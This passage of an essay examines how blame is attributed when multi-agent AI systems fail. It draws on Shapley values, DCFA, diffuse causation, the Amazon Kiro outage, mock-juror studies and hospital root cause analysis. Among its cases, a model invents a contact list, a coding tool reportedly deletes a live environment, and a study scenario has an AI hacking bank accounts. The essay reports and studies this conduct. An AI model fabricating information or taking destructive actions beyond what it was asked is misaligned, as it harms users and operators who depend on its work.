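This situation is more likely than it sounds when the agents are language models. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two copies of one model reading the same message are probably even more likely to make the same mistake. A company that adds a second agent as a check may therefore get the same mistake twice and find the failure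 harder to attribute.

A Shapley division does assign the two errors some of the loss, but less than one might expect. There are now six conditions: the two wrong amounts, the quoted limit, the narrow check, the missing cap and the workload. Agent A's error makes the difference only in orders where the other four conditions come before it and agent B's error comes after it, which is 24 of 720 orders. The same count applies to agent B's error, so each wrong amount gets one thirtieth of the loss, or $126, while each of the other four conditions gets $882. Adding a second agent's identical mistake has therefore lowered the mistakes' combined share from a fifth to a fifteenth. The Shapley value measures how much the outcome depended on each condition, so a company would be unwise to treat the shares as degrees of fault.

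The obvious remedy is to test corrections in combination, as *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* proposes. Correcting both intake agents saves the money, so the smallest repair that targets the agents' mistakes is to correct both. But a run of 33 steps has 528 pairs of corrections to test, compared with 33 single corrections, and a careful tester would replay each several times. In practice, a tool would have to guess which pairs were worth trying.

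*DCFA* changes the definition instead. If several errors contribute to a failure and no single correction fully reverses it, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure the most. This works when each error adds separately to the loss. If one agent overstated the refund by $3,780 and another overstated the shipping fee by $30, correcting the refund would remove most of the loss, so a developer should start there. The definition does not single out either of the two intake agents, because correcting either one alone leaves the whole $3,780 lost.

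DCFA's software would still break the tie because of how it calculates the reduction. It generates a corrected version of every step, then replaces the original steps one at a time, starting with the first. After each replacement, a language model simulates the final outcome, and the software measures how closely the text of that outcome resembles the right answer. Each step's score is the improvement when that step is corrected, with all earlier steps already corrected.

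In the refund variant, correcting agent A at step 2 changes nothing. Correcting agent B at step 3 then reduces the payment to $420, if the simulation recalculates it from the two requests. Agent B gets all the blame, although agent A made the same mistake. If the agents had acted in reverse order, agent A would have been blamed instead. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over every order, while DCFA uses only the order in the trace.

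In the paper's example, three agents tried to find a missing character in a piece of code over 15 steps. At step 8, the web-browsing agent brought back incomplete definitions. The coordinating agent passed them on unchecked at step 9, and another agent made up a solution from them at step 12. The system answered "k", but the right answer was a backtick. DCFA chose step 12 because it estimated that correcting this step would reduce the failure the most, and that correcting step 8 or 9 would help but not fully solve the problem.

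Step 12 is a sensible place to begin repairs, since inventing an answer is worse than searching badly. But the system's answer was wrong, and it is hard to see what it would mean to reduce that failure by half. The software has to use text similarity as a substitute, and a payment of $4,200 is worded much like one of $420 even though it is ten times as large. The paper warns against using DCFA to judge accountability without human oversight, and there is good reason to take the warning seriously, because the score can change with the order of two equal mistakes.

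Wu's study describes a real failure with much the same structure as that of the two intake agents. An evening digest failed two days running because earlier jobs had used up a backup provider's free quota, but the user received only the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The provider's response included the real reason, but one program kept only a short error string, and the next program would have dropped the details anyway. Repairing either program alone would apparently have left the user with the same useless message. These were ordinary programs, not AI agents, so the case shows only that such failures happen in the systems around agents.

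### Harm without a mistake

C can also be empty because nobody made a mistake. In a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues call one version of this "diffuse causation". They list it as one of three reasons why people may be unable to say which agent caused an outcome. The other two are that the record is incomplete, or that it is complete but the decisive step is hard to pick out. In diffuse causation, the harm comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions, so no decisive step exists. Better records help with the other two problems, they say, but a diffuse failure can only be attributed to all the participating agents together.

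The duplicate refund, in which every agent followed its instructions and the company paid $420 twice, fits this description. Unlike the two wrong amounts, this failure would have been easy to prevent by changing one action, since withholding either payment would have saved $420. C is still empty, because neither payment was a mistake.

Wu reports an incident of this kind that lasted 13 hours. The assistant finished a task and saved a note about it in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. The assistant used this as a scratch file, but the surrounding software treated any text in it as a signal to start a routine status check, in which the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention. Another component removed such acknowledgements from outgoing messages. The user kept writing and got no reply, though every component worked as designed. A different filename would have prevented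 the failure, but calling the choice of filename a mistake assumes that the assistant should have known about the rule. The fix was to stop the assistant from writing to files with special meanings.

With large numbers of agents, both reasons for an empty C can apply at once. Imagine a payment service that fails when it receives more than 1,000 requests in a minute. At noon, 1,200 agents working for different companies each send one legitimate request, and the service goes down. No agent did anything wrong, and removing any one request would still have left too many. Reid and colleagues describe similar failures in which many agents respond to the same signal at the same moment, and compare them to flash crashes in financial markets.

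There is little evidence that diffuse causation is common in today's agent systems. Reid and colleagues offer an analytical framework but don't count cases. They also describe a related failure in which, without any initial error, agents gradually adapt to one another until their shared assumptions no longer match reality. But the real example they give did begin with an error. In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. The shared file made the error last much longer, but the invented list passes the but-for test, and o3 was clearly wrong to invent it.

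Some of the evidence they cite supports the attribution researchers. In a study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received, so an early mistake can be enough to ruin a run.

An investigator who cannot find a decisive step should also hesitate to conclude that there isn't one. Qi and colleagues describe the usual difficulty as opacity, where an error passes through several rounds of interaction until its origin is hard to see. A failure with diffuse causes looks the same to the investigator. To tell the two apart, the investigator needs either a complete record and enough replays to show that no single correction would have prevented the failure, or a good argument that no action was a mistake.

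Existing benchmarks cannot show how often C is empty, because the Who&When experts had to name an agent for every failure and every run in Who&When Pro has a planted decisive error. Researchers could estimate this by taking ordinary failures, correcting each suspect step in turn and counting the runs that no correction rescued. The repair experiments come close, but they measure how many runs a diagnosis can rescue, and a run may still fail simply because the diagnosis was wrong.

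Some tools have begun to account for errors, such as breakdowns in coordination, that appear only when someone reads the logs of two or more agents together. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) call these "global errors" in *VerifyMAS*. They found that methods that start by examining individual agents work well on errors visible in one agent's log but poorly on global ones. Their own method starts with a list of possible errors and uses a model to judge whether the whole trace supports, contradicts or leaves open each one. After that, it identifies who was responsible, and it can name several agents.

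This improves on a tool that has to return one agent and one step, and the option to leave a question open is useful when a log is incomplete. But once Qiao and colleagues' method determines that an error occurred, it has to choose the responsible agents from those that took part in the run. For the duplicate refund, it might correctly find a failure of coordination and then name the second intake agent or the payment agent. The missing safeguard was a check for earlier refunds on the same order, which was not the job of any agent in the run.

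## Does naming one culprit produce scapegoats?

An attribution tool that wrongly names the intake agent does the agent no harm. Software has no job or reputation to lose, and as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out, an AI system cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim under current American tort law. Scapegoating means blaming one party for a failure that many parties' decisions produced. When that party is software, scapegoating matters only if it harms people. In a debugging session, a wrong finding may only waste a developer's afternoon. The risk is greater when the same finding goes into an incident report, because managers, customers and courts read such reports to learn who should answer for the loss.

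In the refund case, the finding "intake agent, step 2" could draw attention away from the people who designed the system. A manager could order a better prompt and close the file without asking who issued the payment agent's credentials with no cap. Nobody would be unfairly blamed, but the person responsible for the missing cap would never have to explain the decision.

Blame could also pass from the agent to the nearest human. An auditor who accepts that the agent made the error still needs to hold a person responsible. The reviewer is easier to find than whoever set the workload at 300 approvals a day, because the transfer went through the reviewer's queue.

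The company could instead blame the vendor that supplied the language model. This might be partly fair, for example if the vendor had changed the model without warning and the new version copied figures less reliably. But the company chose to let a model's output move money without checking it against the order, and saying "the AI made a mistake" would draw attention away from that choice.

### The moral crumple zone

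*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for cases in which people wrongly blame the nearest human, who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea as the operator taking the blame while the technological system keeps its good reputation. This can happen by accident or intentionally.

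Elish's main aviation example is Air France flight 447, the crash that a commenter on Allspaw's blog blamed on the pilots for holding the nose up. In Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), Elish and a co-author point out that the autopilot disengaged as its designers intended when the frozen speed sensors gave it faulty data. This returned control to pilots who were formally in charge of the aircraft but were not expecting to take over, and who faced flashing lights, loud warnings and more information than they could take in.

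Dekker would ask why the pilots' actions made sense to them. Elish also asks who benefits when the explanation stops at the pilots, and she answers that the system around them does. MIT Technology Review reports that she sees a parallel in a crash involving a self-driving Uber.

The refund reviewer is in a similar position and can halt any transfer, but has about 90 seconds to consider each one. A company might even keep a reviewer in that position partly so that a human has approved every payment. The idea applies only to people with limited control, so it does not excuse every operator. A reviewer who had ten approvals a day, could see the amount owed next to the amount about to go out, and clicked approve without looking would deserve much of the blame.

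Elish studied several high-profile accidents and their media coverage. Such cases can show that moral crumple zones exist and how they form, but not how often operators are blamed unfairly.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon's dispute with the *Financial Times* over an outage in December 2025 is a more recent test of the idea. Amazon offers developers an AI coding tool called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings behind the service. The outage lasted 13 hours.

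The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports more of the newspaper's findings. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally require it. A senior employee also described another outage, involving Amazon's Q Developer, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

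Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 with a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false.

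The 13-hour duration and the words "delete and recreate" are unconfirmed and rest on the newspaper's anonymous sources. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters that a cost-management feature had gone down in December, but Amazon's post gives no duration and does not describe what Kiro did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

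Amazon has a reasonable case. Its spokesperson said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If the role had been configured properly, presumably neither the tool nor a careless human could have deleted anything important. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, similarly told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI. Someone who wanted to prevent a repeat would be right to start with the permissions.

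But this does not support the conclusion "not AI". If the newspaper's account is correct, the outage had several necessary causes, and Kiro's choice was one of them, because a more modest repair would have done no damage that day even with the same excessive permissions. A person could have made the same mistake, which shows that the permissions were dangerous but does not rule out the tool as a cause. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be relevant, but the company gave no error rates to check it against.

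"User error" is also a strange name for the fault Amazon describes. A misconfigured role is a condition that exists before anyone starts work, and Amazon does not say who configured it. AWS changed the controls around engineers by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also trained staff, which is the remedy where many hospital investigations stop. If AWS thought a second approval would help prevent a repeat, the lack of one was probably a contributing factor in December.

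Amazon makes Kiro, runs AWS, employs the engineer and investigated the outage. An explanation that blames the user protects one of its products, much as Elish's crumple zone protects a technological system. This is a reason to examine the explanation closely, but it does not make it false. Neither Amazon's post nor The Decoder's account names the engineer or mentions any punishment, so there is no evidence that a particular person suffered. It is also unclear how little control the engineer had. If engineers chose to let the agent work without intervening, as the senior employee said, they had more control than the pilots of flight 447.

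The opposite simplification is to blame the tool. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the organisation's official view. It attributes the outage to a malfunction of Kiro and calls the tool's changes unauthorised, although the newspaper had reported that engineers allowed them. Someone who read only this entry would have little reason to ask who had granted the permissions.

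### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon was soon involved in a second dispute of this kind. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts.

According to Fortune (2026), CNBC and the *Financial Times* saw internal documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the outages.

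Amazon replied in another post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

This is close to the refund story, in which the policy agent quoted a limit from an outdated file. Amazon's own account includes at least four conditions: the wiki page was out of date, the tool turned it into advice, the engineer acted on the advice, and nothing limited the damage. Calling the result a user error singles out the engineer's action. Amazon could fairly reply that an engineer who read the wiki directly might have made the same mistake, but then the outdated page explains the failure better than the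 engineer does.

The deleted reference also has two plausible explanations. Someone may have wanted to keep AI out of the record, or the first draft may have been wrong, since one incident involving an AI tool would not amount to a trend. An outsider cannot tell which is right without the documents and the engineers' own accounts.

The remedy is also disputed. Fortune cites a report that Amazon would have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. The effect of any such requirement would depend on the senior engineers' workload, as with the refund reviewer.

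### How people divide blame between humans and AI

Company statements show whom the companies blame, but not whether anyone else agrees. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 laypeople a story in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately on several questions, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the losses, and the AI 78 and the user 45 for blame.

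A second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. The user either set the goal of making money and told the AI to hack accounts, set only the goal, or did neither.

| What the human chose | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Goal only | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| Neither | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Most of the difference came from who chose the harmful means. The paper reports recruiting 159 people but analysing 162, a discrepancy unlikely to explain gaps this large. If the reports about Kiro are right, the outage resembles the middle row, because engineers wanted a change and the tool chose deletion. Many people would then be inclined to blame the AI more than the engineer, contrary to Amazon's explanation.

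Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, having the AI give the instruction and the human carry it out. Participants consistently judged the human to be the greater cause, even when the human and the AI had done the same thing. This is relevant to the retail incident, in which an engineer acted on a tool's advice, but the comparison is loose because hacking bank accounts is obviously wrong and following a company wiki is not.

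In another study, the researchers added the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell while those of the AI did not. Each party had its own scale, so a high rating for the developer did not require a lower one for the user. Participants seem to have judged the user less harshly when they also considered the developer. A tool whose output leaves out designers and managers might therefore make the person closest to the failure look worse, even if it never accuses that person.

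Carro and Lagnado also split the AI into a language model and an agentic component that acted on its output, and participants saw the agentic component as the greater cause. In the refund system, the same judgment could draw attention to the payment agent, which sent the money.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign an AI's share of the blame when the AI cannot be held at fault. They recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, and each judged two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. The stories concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first learned simple tests for fault, including the but-for test. They then divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal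 person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the points again without it.

In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the checks (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story, and they did so more often when the deploying company had contributed to the harm. One participant gave 65 points of blame to an AI that had deleted business data without asking anyone, and none to its maker, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The company had contributed to the harm in this story, so the answer is an example of how blaming an agent can obscure the role of the people behind it. Another participant gave the AI 35 points but noted that it could delete files only if the deploying company's settings allowed it.

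The next table follows three participants who gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first round.

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Participant A moved all the AI's points to the company that deployed it. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions by dividing each by 0.85. Participant C gave the company less than before, and the victim and the user more.

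Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 judgments that passed the checks. In 71 of the 97, or 73%, at least part of its share then went to the victim, the user or both. This is the figure most likely to alarm people, but it counts participants like B, who only rescaled the numbers. Setting the AI's share aside in proportion is a normal way for American courts to deal with a party that cannot pay. Measured against that standard, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (The calculation is impossible for the two judgments that gave the AI all the fault.)

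Those 26 are about 7% of all the judgments in the study. Some of the movement may also be ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide 100 points exactly the same way twice. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that when people blame an AI and then learn that it cannot bear fault, a minority shift extra blame to the person who used it or the person it harmed. At the refund company, the reviewer could similarly receive extra blame once an auditor rules out "the agent did it" as an answer.

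### Agents that accuse one another

None of these participants saw the output of an attribution tool. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested one in *POIROT*, but they measured its accuracy, not its effect on people. The tool has the agents in a failed run work out the cause themselves. First, a separate language model lists every component where the failure could have started, including software, hardware and people. Each agent then reviews its own part in the run and writes a report. The agents read one another's reports, question one another and vote privately. Software combines the votes into one attribution.

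The researchers had agents vote at different points to test how much each stage helped, and compared the results with those of a single model that read the whole record. They used three language models and three sets of failures. One set was 121 short runs from Who&When. The other two came from a simulated children's rehabilitation clinic and a simulated trading firm, where the researchers had planted the errors.

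Agents that voted after writing only their own reports beat the single model in all nine combinations, by up to 50 percentage points. Accuracy fell when the agents read one another's reports, because they tended to settle on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Questioning one another reduced some of this agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy, and it cost far more.

The agents' shared document ended with a list of components that more than one agent had flagged. Such a list could easily make a component look like the proven cause because several agents suspected it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare the effect to an informational cascade, in which people who see others' judgments before giving their own settle on the most visible answer. This is a reason for human investigators to collect written accounts before a meeting. The effect is weaker evidence of anything like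 a motive to scapegoat, since the agents may have treated one another's reports as evidence.

The way POIROT counts votes has another consequence for people. A vote's weight is

w = 0.25 + ½(1 − d/N)

where N is the number of components that could be at fault and d is the number of entries in which the vote differs from a vote by the agent against itself. Suppose that the refund system has seven such components, namely the four agents, the reviewer, the policy file and the payment credentials. An agent that accuses only itself has d = 0 and a weight of 0.75. An agent that accuses only one other component has d = 2 and a weight of about 0.61. If the intake agent accuses itself and the other three agents accuse the reviewer, the intake agent scores 0.75 and the reviewer 1.82. The reviewer takes the blame and has no vote, because only agents vote.

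POIROT can at least name a file or a machine, unlike a tool limited to agents and steps. But in these tests it was given the number of culprits, which an investigator would not know in advance, and it always named at least one. It also takes its list of suspects from a written description of the system, so the manager who set the reviewer's workload would be on the list only if the description mentioned that manager.

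### The missing experiment

No published study appears to show that automated attribution itself increases scapegoating. Carro and Lagnado studied how people assign blame without such a tool, as did Nguyen and colleagues. POIROT's errors show that a group of agents can agree on the wrong culprit, but the researchers did not examine whether this led anyone to treat a person unfairly. In the Amazon cases, the disputed explanations came from company statements, and the published accounts do not mention attribution software.

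Existing experiments also give reasons to expect opposite effects from naming the intake agent. It might take some blame off the reviewer, because people readily hold an AI responsible for something it chose to do, but it might equally draw attention away from the managers who set up the system. If the company later has to name a person, some of the agent's blame could return to the reviewer, as happened to some users in the mock-juror study.

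Researchers could test this with the refund case. One group of managers would read only the trace, a second would read the trace and the finding "intake agent, step 2", and a third would read the trace and the five conditions. Each manager would divide responsibility among the agent, the reviewer, the company's managers and the model's vendor, and choose one change to make. The researchers would then remove the agent from the list and ask again. If the second group blamed the reviewer or the vendor more than the first group did, or was less likely to choose the payment cap, the tool's finding would have caused the difference.

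## Do multi-cause investigations work better?

Critics of the single root cause recommend looking for several contributing factors and the conditions that produced them. Hospitals offer the best test because they have used both approaches to investigate real harm. In the mid-1990s, according to an article in American Nurse, the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began requiring root cause analyses of serious events. England's National Health Service (NHS) also relied on the method but has since moved to a framework built around several interacting factors. Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to either approach, so the comparison is rough.

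### Root cause analysis in hospitals

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed the mistake and safely repeated the procedure. The investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital planned a training programme, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later, another surgeon there chose the wrong lens and implanted it in a different patient.

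The investigators found two causes, and either was a reasonable place to act. But the remedies were weak because they mostly relied on people being careful and did nothing obvious to keep a second lens out of the room. The equivalent in the refund case would be a memo asking the reviewer to check more carefully.

Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with root cause analysis in healthcare, and only one is about the search for a single cause. They think the name encourages investigators to tell a simple story in which one event leads to the next. The other problems are mostly practical, and a hospital would still have them if it stopped using the term "root cause". Local staff without specialist expertise usually investigate, with a deadline of 60 days in the UK or 45 in the United States. They need to stay on good terms with colleagues, so they may settle on a cause that suits everyone.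 They tend to choose weak remedies, and hospitals carry out only an estimated 45% to 70% of the recommended actions. Staff often don't hear what an investigation found, and each investigation usually covers one incident at one organisation. Hospitals are also confused about blame, and they have no direct control over outsiders who contributed to the harm, such as equipment suppliers.

Investigators who use root cause analysis often name more than one cause. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) covers two years of reports from 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong. TapRooT's *Research on Root Cause Analysis Effectiveness in a Healthcare Setting*, a summary on a commercial site, puts the total at 504 root causes in 214 reports, or about 2.4 each. The disappointing results in hospitals therefore came from a method that already allowed several causes, and attribution tools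 that must return one agent and one step are narrower than that method.

*Hospital managers' experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* (Liepelt and Kirchhoff, 2025) cites a study of 302 analyses at one American teaching hospital over eight years, which found that most proposed solutions were weak actions, unlikely to prevent future mistakes. Training was the most common solution (20%), followed by changes in process (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Training and policy reinforcement made up only about a third of the solutions, so "most" is right only if many of the others were weak too. The hospital's experience with retained surgical objects is more telling, because new cases kept occurring even though the hospital analysed every one.

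Reviews of whether root cause analysis reduces harm reach different conclusions. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies from the Department of Veterans Affairs, all of which reported improvement after hospitals made the changes that an analysis had recommended. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 articles and calls the method useful for identifying causes "but not for implementing effective measures to prevent their recurrence", as quoted in TapRooT's *Why Does Healthcare Root Cause Analysis Fail?*

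Both reviews could be right, because Shah and colleagues looked only at changes that hospitals had actually made. But the ten studies they reviewed were all retrospective and measured success in different ways. A hospital that acts after an unusually bad spell will often improve no matter what it does.

*False Dawns and New Horizons in Patient Safety Research and Practice* (Mannion and Braithwaite, 2017) reports that care harms about one hospital patient in ten, and that this rate has hardly changed despite mandatory root cause analysis and many other safety programmes. The flat rate doesn't prove that any one programme failed, since harm might have risen without it, but it does make a large benefit from root cause analysis unlikely.

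### England's new framework

NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) gives the official reasons for moving away from root cause analysis. NHS England accepts that the method's designers meant it to cover whole systems, but says that in practice it prompts "simple linear cause-and-effect analysis" and has consistently failed to deliver the benefits needed.

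The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced a framework from 2015. Investigators now consider six parts of a work system: people, tasks, tools and technology, the internal environment, the organisation and the external environment. They look for how these parts affected one another and study how staff do the work on ordinary days, which may differ from the written procedure.

PSIRF also changes which incidents hospitals investigate. The old rules required an investigation of every incident above a threshold of seriousness. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* abolishes the threshold, although hospitals must still fully investigate some incidents, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. For others, staff can choose a lighter method, such as a structured discussion of what they expected and what happened. If they already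 understand the contributing factors and are working on them, they may decide not to investigate at all. By this reasoning, a company that had already traced three overpayments to outdated policy files should spend its time fixing the files instead of investigating a fourth overpayment.

Early reports on the change favour the idea but are more cautious about how it works in practice. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates safety problems across the NHS in England. In HSSIB's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*, senior investigator Mel Ottewill says that staff strongly agree with the systems approach but that it needs more attention to implementation and resources. HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* finds that investigations often cover only one part of a patient's journey. Patient Safety Learning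 found gaps in hospitals' plans, including in how they ensure that staff act on recommendations and monitor the results. Peerally and colleagues had already described both weaknesses in investigations that used root cause analysis.

HSSIB also found that coroners' expectations can influence how an organisation responds to an incident. NHS England wants learning kept entirely separate from inquiries into blame or cause of death, but a hospital that expects questions from a coroner has a reason to run a full investigation even when it would learn little from it.

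### Fourteen reports from one mental health trust

Root causes look least plausible in mental healthcare, so if multi-cause investigations work better anywhere, they should work better there. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 articles on how services investigate suicides. Root cause analysis was the dominant method, but several of the articles objected that suicide follows from many factors interacting over time, and that investigators concentrated on the patient's last contact with clinicians.

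*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compares investigations from before and after PSIRF at an NHS trust that provides mental health services to about 1.4 million people. The researchers randomly picked seven of the 28 comprehensive root cause analyses the trust completed in a year before PSIRF, and used all seven systems-based investigations it completed in a year afterwards. They scored every report from 0 to 2 on each of eight questions about its quality, then classified every recommendation by how much protection it was likely to give.

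The classification came from a hierarchy safety engineers use to control hazards. Removing or replacing the hazard is the most effective measure. Design controls, which put a barrier between people and the hazard, come next. Administrative controls, such as training, policies and reminders, are the weakest, because they work only if people follow them.

| | Root cause analysis | Systems-based |
|---|---|---|
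| Reports | 7 | 7 |
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Removing or replacing the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Design controls | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Administrative controls | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |

Quality scores rose, but only three of the eight differences were statistically significant. Investigators involved patients, families and staff more, took a systems approach more consistently, and focused their recommendations more on the system. They also used less blaming language and were more inclined to treat human error as a symptom, but with seven reports in each group, those differences could be due to chance. Challinor and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring tool was designed for systems-based investigations, so the newer reports scored well partly because their writers were following the guidance that the tool checks for.

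The remedies barely changed. The most common recommendation under both methods was to reinforce an existing policy or standard, at 16% for root cause analysis and 19% for the newer reports. The older reports included six recommendations to change staffing, the physical environment or the services the trust paid for, while the newer reports included none.

Percentages understate the increase in stronger recommendations. The systems-based reports had 15 recommendations above the weakest level, about two per report, compared with 10 in the older reports, about one and a half per report. But each newer report also had about 17 administrative recommendations, so a manager would have had to pick the two stronger ones out of a much longer list.

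The incidents also differed. All seven systems-based investigations concerned non-accidental deaths or homicides, while the older set included a medication error and a patient's physical deterioration. Strong controls may be harder to find for suicide than for a drug mix-up. Challinor and colleagues point out that the hierarchy suits stable hazards, whereas mental healthcare depends on clinicians' judgment and patients' choices. The study covered one trust soon after the change, so investigators may still improve with practice. So far, the new method seems to have changed how investigators describe harm more than the actions they recommend.

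### The revised London Protocol

The London Protocol, a method for investigating clinical incidents that dates from 2004, has moved in the same direction. *From Blame to Learning* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 edition. Investigators using it identify what went wrong in a patient's care, then ask which defences worked, failed or were missing. They look for contributing factors at eight levels, from the patient and the individual clinician up to the institutional context. The new edition gives patients and families a larger role and includes cases in which the system prevented harm.

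Its editors also want fewer and deeper investigations, with recommendations that are specific, achievable and possible to budget for. An investigator might recommend a particular procedure for handing over patients between shifts instead of "better communication". That is easier to carry out and check, but it would still be an administrative control, which is a weak kind of measure.

De Micco and colleagues give a more encouraging example from Tuscany. After a cluster of prescribing errors, investigators found that the main contributing factors were badly designed prescribing software and poor communication at handovers. The organisation standardised the handovers and redesigned the software, a kind of remedy that root cause analysis seldom produced. De Micco and colleagues report measurable gains in safety. But this is one success in a review that did not select its literature systematically,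 so it cannot show how often the protocol leads to such remedies.

### Would another team find the same factors?

Card doubted that two teams using the five whys would reach the same results, and the same test should apply to the critics' own methods. Liepelt and Kirchhoff note that a reliable technique gives consistent results whoever uses it. Analysts have more to decide in a systemic investigation than in a search for one step, so they have more to disagree about.

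Safety researchers often compare STAMP, Leveson's control-based model, with HFACS (the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) and AcciMap. With HFACS, analysts sort their findings into fixed categories based on Reason's model: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, supervision and organisational influences. With AcciMap, which grew out of Rasmussen's work, they draw the factors on a diagram with levels from government down to physical events, and connect them with arrows.

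In the refund case, analysts using any of the three methods would probably find the missing cap and the reviewer's workload. With HFACS, one analyst might classify 300 approvals a day as a failure of supervision and another as an organisational influence. They would also have to decide whether an AI agent's mistake counts as an unsafe act, since the categories describe people. Two analysts using AcciMap could agree that the workload belongs on the diagram but connect it to different decisions higher up. An analyst using STAMP would be most likely to notice that nobody compared refunds paid with refunds owed, because the method involves looking for missing feedback.

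Fixed categories should make it easier for analysts to agree on labels, but they may still disagree about what mattered, and a shared list can lead everyone to miss the same thing.

Two of the researchers on Challinor's team scored four of the reports separately, and their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But both were reading the same finished reports, so the study cannot show whether a second team of investigators, interviewing the same staff, would have found the same factors.

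A proper test would send separate teams to investigate the same incident and compare the factors they identified, the links they drew between those factors, and their recommendations. Agreement on recommendations matters most. If one team emphasised the narrow check and another the missing cap, but both recommended comparing every payment with the order, their disagreement would do the company little harm.

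### Priorities, proof and cost

The best practical objection to multi-cause investigation is that a list of every factor doesn't show where to start, as the trust's long lists of recommendations illustrate. A developer who names one decisive error at least has something to fix first. Peerally and colleagues add that organisations that cannot set priorities may spend heavily on preventing a very rare event.

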